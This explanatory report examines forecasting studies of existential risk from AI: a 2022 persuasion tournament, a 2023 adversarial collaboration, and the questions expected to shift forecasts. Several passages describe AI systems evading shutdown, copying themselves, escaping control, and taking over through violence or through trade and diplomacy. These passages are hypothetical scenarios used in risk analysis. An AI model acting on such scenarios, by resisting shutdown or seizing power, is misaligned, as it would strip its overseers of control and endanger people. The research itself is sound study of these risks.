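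Some evidence about intent is starting to appear. According to Enikos, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. Some requests seemed to come from state laboratories, which Righetti's model of lone attackers does not cover. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research showing that Boko Haram militants used several chatbots for combat operations and to design explosives. This is evidence that violent groups will use AI to build weapons, though it concerns explosives rather than pathogens.

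AI companies could learn more by counting such requests over time. But they can't tell from a request alone whether it came from a terrorist, a curious student or a vaccine researcher, or whether the sender would have carried out an attack. They also can't see what people ask an open model on their own computers.

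## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Laboratory trials can test whether AI helps novices make viruses, but no trial can settle the chance of human extinction by 2100. So in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts discuss it on the same teams, and paid them for arguments their teammates found useful. The tournament covered nuclear war and pathogens as well as AI, which helps show whether the disagreement about AI was unusual.

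### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The full tournament report lists 80 experts, while Hadshar counts 89. Of the experts in the report, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate change. The other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

Participants estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. As in LEAP's later questions, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

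Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director, who described four stages:

1. Participants made private forecasts and explained their reasons.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their answers.
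3. The organisers merged superforecaster and expert teams, and participants could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

The organisers also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people expect their best score when they report the probability they really believe. The Brier score is a simple example. It penalises a forecast r by (1 − r)² if the event happens and by r² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects a penalty of

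0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²

which is smallest when r is 20%.

A bonus for accurate forecasts about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already argued that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. It proposed reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what superforecasters and experts will forecast and earn more the closer they get.

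Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a test of reciprocal scoring in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. People paid for matching superforecasters did about as well as people paid for matching the real outcome, and both groups beat people who had no incentive. But superforecasters have a good record on short-run questions, and if they share a mistake about 2100, reciprocal scoring rewards anyone who predicts that mistake. The tournament's headline results also come from participants' own beliefs, which they reported separately and were not paid for in this way.

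### Where the gap was largest

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. The table gives each group's final median forecasts for 2100. For each specific danger, the experts are specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
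|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural events, such as asteroid impacts | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The groups' estimates differed by almost ten percentage points for an AI catastrophe and by less than half a point for extinction through nuclear war. But the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction. The disagreement about AI therefore stands out much more when measured in expected deaths than when measured by how much evidence it would take to change a sceptic's mind.

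The groups also disagreed about engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%. Biosecurity experts gave a far higher estimate than superforecasters for an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity. The tournament can't show whether argument would have narrowed this gap, because the organisers asked the pathogen questions only in a single survey afterwards. They kept these questions out of the main event because their funders feared spreading dangerous information.

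The agreement about asteroids rules out one simple explanation, that experts exaggerate every small probability. Scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the groups also agreed on how much the planet would warm, but disagreed about events without precedent.

Experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe was to lead to human extinction. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median estimate for catastrophe gives about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity.

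### What they disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050.

The two groups differed far more on what such AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become. People who agree on when "advanced AI" will arrive may still expect it to have very different capabilities.

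In their written arguments, worried participants expected rapid progress to continue, thought it would be hard to give AI systems the intended goals, and expected people to put AI in charge of important systems because it was efficient. Sceptics expected progress to slow and governments to regulate dangerous systems. Several teams also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people worldwide belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down.

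This is a good argument that AI is unlikely to cause extinction as the tournament defined it, but a weak argument that AI is unlikely to go rogue. The tournament had no question about a permanent loss of control that left most people alive, so its figures could understate how much some participants feared that outcome.

After the tournament, a survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. However, the survey question didn't specify AI as the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from any cause at 1%, and experts across all fields at 6%. The survey therefore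 doesn't clearly show that assuming powerful AI made anyone more worried.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests that these estimates may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, but says the data can't show whether that view is justified or just pessimism or optimism. In either case, an argument about AI alone would leave part of the disagreement unaddressed.

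The groups were closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. A person can think a danger unlikely and still believe that too few people are working on it.

### Four months of argument

AI experts and superforecasters both lowered their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. The experts went from 6% in their first private answers to a final median of 3%, and the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' forecast fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

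Both sides' medians fell, and the experts' fell further, so the two sides did not meet in the middle. Karger doubts that the change means much. It is statistically significant only if participants' forecasts were independent, and they had spent months talking to one another. News during the summer may also have reassured some experts that people were taking AI safety more seriously.

Some of the exchanges were unproductive. Karger describes an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. In a more productive exchange, a sceptic thought it was a mystery how AI could ever understand cause and effect, and McCluskey persuaded them by pointing to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. But McCluskey suspected the sceptic had other objections that never came up.

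*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation for the persistent disagreement. People look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome won't be known for decades. The participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

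That pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is better evidence of bias, although someone could misjudge how worried others are and still be right about the risk.

### Objections from participants

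Another possible reason for the stalemate is that many participants hardly argued. One wrote in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of their group took part in the discussion, which they called "barely above 'normal Internet person' level". Another lost interest when nobody on their team started a conversation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament also spread attention over too many subjects. McCluskey counted 59 questions and thought the discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

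Karger accepts much of this. The organisers never put people in a room together or required them to spend a set time on a disagreement. They also collected too few early answers to the short-run questions to tell whether those forecasts converged. The institute designed its 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to fix these problems, but the two sides still barely changed their views.

Participants on both sides also questioned one another's knowledge of AI. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. A more sceptical participant found that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. One commenter believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster and said they didn't deserve the label. A biology expert complained that the rules on dangerous information had made it harder to explain to superforecasters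 why synthetic biology was so worrying.

The organisers chose the experts from several hundred applicants by checking their publications and work history, but they don't claim that the group represents each field. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a major danger, so selection may have widened the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Karger points out that selection could also have narrowed it. The most worried experts may have been too busy working to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them, while three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

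Background material may also have influenced the answers. The notes for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, close to the experts' first median of 6%. The superforecasters had the same notes but answered 0.5%, so if the list pulled people towards 5%, it affected the experts much more than the superforecasters.

The percentage scale is a harder problem, because people may not use small percentages consistently. In the institute's survey of the public, showing respondents a list of rare events and their odds lowered the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 from 2% to one in 30 million. When the institute later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it, perhaps meaning only "extremely unlikely". As of 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, so some of the gap between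 the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could reflect how the two groups use small numbers.

### Scoring the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

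| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts had expected the olympiad gold in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035.

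The AI experts' forecasts made the olympiad result a little under four times as likely as the superforecasters' did. Multiplying the probabilities for all four results raises that factor to about 65, but this treats the results as independent, when the same advances in language models improved all four scores. On either figure, the AI experts deserve more trust than the superforecasters about how fast AI would improve on such tests.

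By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate.

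On the questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the trend formula.

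### Whether accurate forecasters were more worried

Short-run accuracy did not help decide whose long-run estimates to believe, though the organisers had hoped it would. Correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 participants, the analysis could easily have missed a correlation of up to about 0.15, but one that weak would account for only about 2% of the variation in their estimates.

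The result counts against both sides' appeals to track records. The more accurate participants didn't give lower estimates, so sceptics can't cite the superforecasters' record in support of the 0.38% figure. Worried experts also can't infer from the olympiad result that superforecasters must have underestimated extinction, because people can be wrong about how soon AI will solve hard mathematics and right that governments will control it, or the reverse.

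Karger had warned that people might learn little from the short-run scores. He found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had very similar median short-run forecasts. If both sides give an event the same probability, its outcome can't favour either of them. Many questions were also about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change scores well on those questions, and would continue to until the year of a catastrophe.

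Sceptics have a better argument in the reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's answers. Participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe was 3% among the top fifth of experts, compared with 12% among AI experts overall.

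This skill may not carry over to events in 2100. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts, so they may have known what their colleagues thought. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, which would help anyone with low estimates predict the answers of a group whose estimates are also low.

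The next set of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1.

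## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: eight weeks of discussion between opponents

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to address the main complaints about its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, paid them by the hour, and had them discuss only this subject for eight weeks. If too little effort or poor understanding had caused the gap between forecasts in the tournament, the two sides' estimates should have moved closer together.

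### Choosing the opponents

The eleven sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, where each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The researchers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked constructively with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned group, the researchers wanted eleven people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They first took recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers, and for generalists who knew a lot about AI, at organisations such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities.

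The researchers chose people for their opposing views, so the initial gap is a poor measure of how divided experts are in general. The two groups started 250-fold apart on existential catastrophe. In the earlier tournament, whose organisers had not picked people for their views on AI, the two groups ended about eightfold apart on extinction. The new project is more useful as a test of whether long discussion can shrink such a gap.

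### Eight weeks of work

The researchers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had more to read and more sessions to attend, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

Before the discussions began, the researchers asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk from AI. Most of the sceptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned group had no comparable programme of sceptical reading and speakers. The project was therefore a fairly thorough test of whether sceptics could be persuaded to worry more, but a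 weaker test of whether the concerned group could be persuaded to worry less.

Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where participants posted forecasts with their reasons and replied to one another. Moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views, then look for cruxes, which were mostly events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

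### How far the estimates moved

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, both at the start and at the end.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

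The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The changes were more similar when measured as odds of catastrophe, which rose by a fifth for the median sceptic and fell by a quarter for the median concerned participant. Both changes were tiny compared with the initial gap, when the concerned group's odds were more than 300 times the sceptics'.

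It isn't clear that the sceptics became more worried as a group, because their mean fell while their median rose. The median of eleven answers is the sixth-highest, so one or two people can shift it noticeably. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed theirs only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Many people therefore changed their minds a little, with eleven of the 22 participants moving towards the other side and four moving away from it.

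Estimates differed within each group. At the end, the highest sceptical estimate was 2%, close to the lowest concerned estimate of 2.4% but 20,000 times the lowest sceptical estimate.

The six concerned participants who lowered their estimates mostly didn't credit the sceptics. Three cited policy responses to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made people more likely to coordinate to slow or stop AI research. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some useful rules. The project could have prompted that last change, even if no sceptic argued for it.

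Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and the third gave no reason.

GPT-4 had just come out when the project began, and governments were starting to respond to it. The researchers had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same two months without talking to opponents, so they couldn't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news. Good news about policy might have lowered the concerned group's estimates by five points on its own. Or rapid progress in AI might have raised them if the sceptics' arguments hadn't offset it.

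*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected accounts from scholars who had taken part in other such projects, and their results were also mixed. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported that nobody's had, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. Scientific opponents can often run an experiment together, and its result gives both sides a reason to reconsider. The 22 forecasters were arguing about an outcome up to 77 years away, so they could rely only on arguments and the news.

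The sceptics might also have changed their estimates so little because of how the researchers chose them. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, argued against this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The tournament's superforecasters weren't chosen for their scepticism and had barely changed their estimates either, so he concluded that the less sceptical ones would probably have changed little in the second study too. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group added that even people chosen for their low estimates might have raised them by a few points if deeper study had revealed flaws in their initial reasoning.

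That is reasonable, but neither study gave superforecasters with typical views eight weeks to concentrate on AI.

### Whether each side understood the other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked all participants for each side's three best arguments. They then compared how each group described its own case with how its opponents described it.

Both groups gave four of the same arguments for a low risk. Many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and killing everyone would be very hard. The case for danger rests mostly on theory, with little evidence from real events. People would probably also find ways to control AI, as they have with other dangerous technologies.

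The sceptics gave two further arguments that don't appear as separate points in the concerned group's version. One was that there isn't enough evidence to be confident that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. The other was that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction probably won't exist by 2100, even if it arrives later. Rosenberg and colleagues list AI systems' goals and how long AI will take to far surpass people among the main sources of disagreement. The concerned participants may have known both arguments and left them out because they thought other arguments were stronger, but these were the sceptical arguments they most needed to answer.

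The two groups also gave similar accounts of the case for high risk. Both mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of giving AI the intended goals, instrumental convergence, and commercial or political incentives to be careless. Both also said that past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology without precedent.

In the comments, Alex Lawsen noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics argued the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If a sceptic sees five independent steps on the way to disaster and gives each a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. If a worried person sees five independent safeguards that must all hold and gives each a 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is about 41%. Both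 calculations are correct, but the two people disagree about whether disaster requires a long series of failures or only one.

The sceptics left out that argument, but this is weak evidence that they misunderstood their opponents, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made it. The sceptics also emphasised the need for caution about extremely dangerous possibilities, even unlikely ones, much more than the concerned group did. A sceptic can fully accept this argument for caution and still leave their probability at 0.1%, because it is a reason to prepare for a catastrophe but has no bearing on how likely one is.

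Some participants imitated their opponents' tone. One sceptic, writing as a member of the concerned group, began a complaint about the sceptics with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding".

The exercise makes it unlikely that the groups disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. It's weaker evidence that they fully understood them, since people can repeat an argument without seeing why each step follows. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer to develop. The researchers also judged for themselves how well the accounts matched. A harder test would have mixed genuine arguments with imitations and asked each group to identify the ones its own members had written.

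Participants' opinions of the other group were fairly good. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants thought the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got basic facts wrong. The researchers didn't directly ask people whether they felt understood.

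Readers of the results also disagreed about the sceptics' reasoning. One found it unconvincing and suspected that the sceptics hadn't thought deeply enough about the arguments for danger. Another replied that the sceptics had spent 80 hours on the subject, and that people could think about it for hundreds of hours and still find the sceptics' points good.

Lasting differences in personality might explain why discussion had so little effect. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics tended to spend more time on each question, meet deadlines and communicate more by email, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. These are only impressions, and the institute lists the influence of personality as a question for future research.

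### Which disasters divided them most

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed the groups about particular ways that AI might do severe harm. They worded the outcomes so that no event could count under more than one. The medians for the three kinds of extinction were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction that an AI intends | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
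| Extinction that an AI causes unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Extinction through misuse of AI | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The groups disagreed far more about rogue AI deliberately wiping out humanity than about misuse. This scenario accounts for about 12 of the roughly 15 percentage points between their total estimates for extinction, although these totals are rough because they were calculated by adding medians.

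The groups also seem to have ranked the dangers differently. The concerned group's median for deliberate extinction by an AI was 24 times its median for misuse. The sceptics' median was slightly higher for misuse (0.03%) than for deliberate extinction (0.02%), but that difference is too small to rely on in a group of eleven. The ratio between the two groups' medians was larger for deliberate extinction than for misuse, and this finding is much more reliable. The sceptics' estimate for deliberate extinction would have to be about 0.7%, 35 times what it was, to bring that ratio down to 17, the ratio for misuse.

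The three ratios differed, so at least part of the disagreement must be specific to what AI systems might do on their own. General pessimism alone should have produced similar ratios. However, the way the researchers formed the groups may have exaggerated the pattern. High estimates of existential catastrophe from AI often reflect a fear of rogue AI, so choosing people with high and low estimates would also tend to select people who disagree about rogue AI. A similar study that chose people for their opposing views on engineered pathogens might have found its largest gap on that risk.

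The survey also covered two disasters that humanity would survive: the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. With these included, the median estimate of the chance of at least one outcome by 2100 was 35% in the concerned group and 7.6% among the sceptics.

The sceptics' three estimates for extinction add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. The concerned group's add up to 15.5%, a little under half of its 35%. So the typical sceptic saw a real chance that AI would go badly wrong this century, but expected nearly all such disasters to leave many people alive.

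Broadening the set of outcomes seems to have narrowed the gap between the groups more than extending the deadline did. With the deadline still at 2100, including disasters that people survive reduced the ratio between the groups' medians from about 167 for existential catastrophe to less than five. Extending the deadline to a thousand years then reduced it to 1.3, with medians of 40% and 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues, however, take these closer medians as evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods.

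Similar totals could also hide disagreement about what will happen. One person might reach 40% mainly by expecting rogue AI to kill everyone, and another might reach 30% by expecting centuries of misery under governments that use AI to control people. It's also hard to have detailed reasons for a forecast about the year 2900, so the similar figures may reflect little more than both groups' uncertainty about the distant future.

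### Powerful AI with people still in charge

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought "powerful AI" would probably exist by 2100, with median estimates of 90% and 88% respectively. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

Although the groups agreed about 2100, they may have expected such AI at different times. If one person expects it in 2035 and another in 2090, the first must consider 65 years in which it could cause a catastrophe before the deadline, and the second only ten. But this difference in timing can't easily explain a 167-fold gap. If the danger were the same every year after powerful AI arrived, the extra years would make the first person's estimate at most 6.5 times the second's.

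The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing people as the main force that determines what happens in the world, while the sceptics gave 2450. Under the question's wording, AI would by then have at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023.

The typical sceptic therefore expected more than three centuries in which AI was better than people at most mental work but people still ran the world. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Others expected a "long tail" of tasks that only people could do. For example, a system that designs better power stations than any engineer can still depend on people to repair cables after a storm, and those people could refuse. Concerned participants could reply that a sufficiently capable AI would build robots to do the repairs, or persuade or pay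 people to do them. The Forecasting Research Institute still lists the sceptics' long interval between powerful AI and human displacement as needing more explanation.

Part of the 405-year difference may come from how people read the question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments whether it would count as displacement if people chose to follow AI advisers that really served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into machines. Josh Rosenberg replied that the wording included the first case and was ambiguous about the second. He called the question "highly imperfect" and said the team wished it had asked about AI with abilities closer to superintelligence. The two dates are therefore evidence of very different expectations about AI's power, but they don't measure how likely participants thought AI was to seize that power against people's wishes.

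### Takeovers that leave people alive

Greenblatt also objected to the study's main question, which asked about extinction or a lasting collapse of the population or economy. He estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeovers. He thought that in a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and whoever was in power would keep some people alive.

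In one of his examples, AI systems escape human control and kill billions of people while taking over. They leave a reasonable number alive and later give the survivors a tiny share of a vast supply of resources. Neither the population nor the economy ever falls below the study's limits.

In another example, AI systems gain control of an AI company and then ally with a powerful country. They gather influence through trade and diplomacy, and avoid killing people because that would offend their human allies. By the time they no longer need those allies, they are so powerful that they have nothing to gain from killing anyone. People have lost control of their future, but a forecaster certain of this outcome could correctly give the study's question a probability of zero.

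Greenblatt acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the more peaceful cases would be, since everyone alive at the time could still live a full life. He counted them as existential catastrophes because AI systems that didn't represent human interests would control most of the resources humanity might otherwise have used.

Rosenberg replied that the team had wanted a broader definition, closer to Toby Ord's, which also includes a dystopia that humanity can't escape and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Even after interviewing experts, the team couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether either outcome had happened. Its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger.

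He also pointed to the question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, on which the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The team's limited data suggested that using this broader outcome wouldn't change the ranking of cruxes much. The concerned group's answers suggest that most of its members expected deadlier takeovers than Greenblatt did. Their estimate for existential catastrophe was about five eighths of their estimate for mass death, compared with about an eighth for the sceptics. If most existential catastrophes would begin with deaths on that scale, the groups disagreed about both how likely those deaths were and whether humanity could recover from them.

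The tournament's two groups had differed much less on the chance of recovery. The sceptics of 2023 may therefore have been unusually confident that survivors would recover, though the comparison is loose because the tournament's definition of catastrophe required the deaths of only 10% of humanity.

The 60% question only partly addresses Greenblatt's objection. It would count a violent takeover that killed most people, but not one that killed a third of them, or any achieved through trade, law or diplomacy. One sceptic also questioned whether the remaining difference mattered for policy, writing that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same response as a 25% chance.

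Greenblatt suggested asking whether AI systems could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. Rosenberg thought this was a helpful direction. Greenblatt then added a condition, that people either hadn't intended these systems to succeed them or would regret having chosen them. Without it, a society that had deliberately handed power to trustworthy AI systems would count as a victim of a takeover.

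The missing category affects the study's record of changed minds as well as its risk estimates. The concerned participant who moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover is one of the six who lowered their estimates, but may have been no less worried about AI than before.

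## Which evidence was expected to change minds, and what has happened since

Neither side of the 2023 adversarial collaboration persuaded the other, but the participants recorded what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues collected their forecasts on 37 questions, including two asked twice. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. All but one had a deadline of around 2030, so roughly half the time had passed by October 2026.

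For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if it was. The researchers used these two estimates and each participant's current estimate of catastrophe to calculate what that participant's estimate would be if the answer was no.

### How much an answer would change one person's estimate

The researchers used a measure called value of information, which combines the chance of each answer with how much that answer would change a forecast. An alarming event scores low if it is so unlikely that a forecaster expects to learn almost nothing by waiting for it, and so does a likely event that is irrelevant to the forecast.

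The measure builds on the logarithmic score, which rates forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose someone's present estimate is p and new information would change it to q. If q is right, switching from p to q improves their expected score by

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

with logarithms in base 10. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If c is the chance of a yes, the value of information is

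c × D(estimate if yes, p) + (1 − c) × D(estimate if no, p)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. If that doesn't happen, her estimate has to be (20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65%, or about 15.7%. The divergence is about 0.00797 for a yes and 0.00266 for a no, so the value of information is

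0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

The most informative possible question is whether the catastrophe itself will happen. Its value for Alice is about 0.217, and the question about self-copying has 2.08% of that value. The share is small because either answer would leave her very unsure whether a catastrophe was coming, even though it could move her estimate by eight percentage points.

The researchers chose logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Even so, the maximum is about 70 times lower for someone at 0.1% than for someone at 25%, because the first person is already almost certain of the outcome. Expressing results as percentages of the maximum makes the two groups easier to compare.

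The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much any question could be expected to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic who thought such a change was likely should have raised their estimate straight away. One participant reasoned this way and multiplied their forecast by ten, after realising that any change prompted by events in the next seven years would almost certainly be upward.

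For each participant's most informative question, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. So even after learning the answer to that question, the typical participant would expect to keep more than 90% of their uncertainty.

### How much an answer would change a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The researchers used a second measure, value of discrimination, for the expected change in the gap between two people. It adds what each person would gain in expected score by adopting the other's estimate, if the other were right. For estimates a and b, this sum simplifies to

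(a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the present gap between two people's estimates minus the expected gap once the answer to a question is known. A positive value means the two people should end up closer together.

The researchers applied it to all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The question that did best was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. Counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version, it was the best available question for 49 of the pairs, compared with seven for the next best.

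For the one-hour version, the pair in the middle of the ranking was a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points | Gap on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
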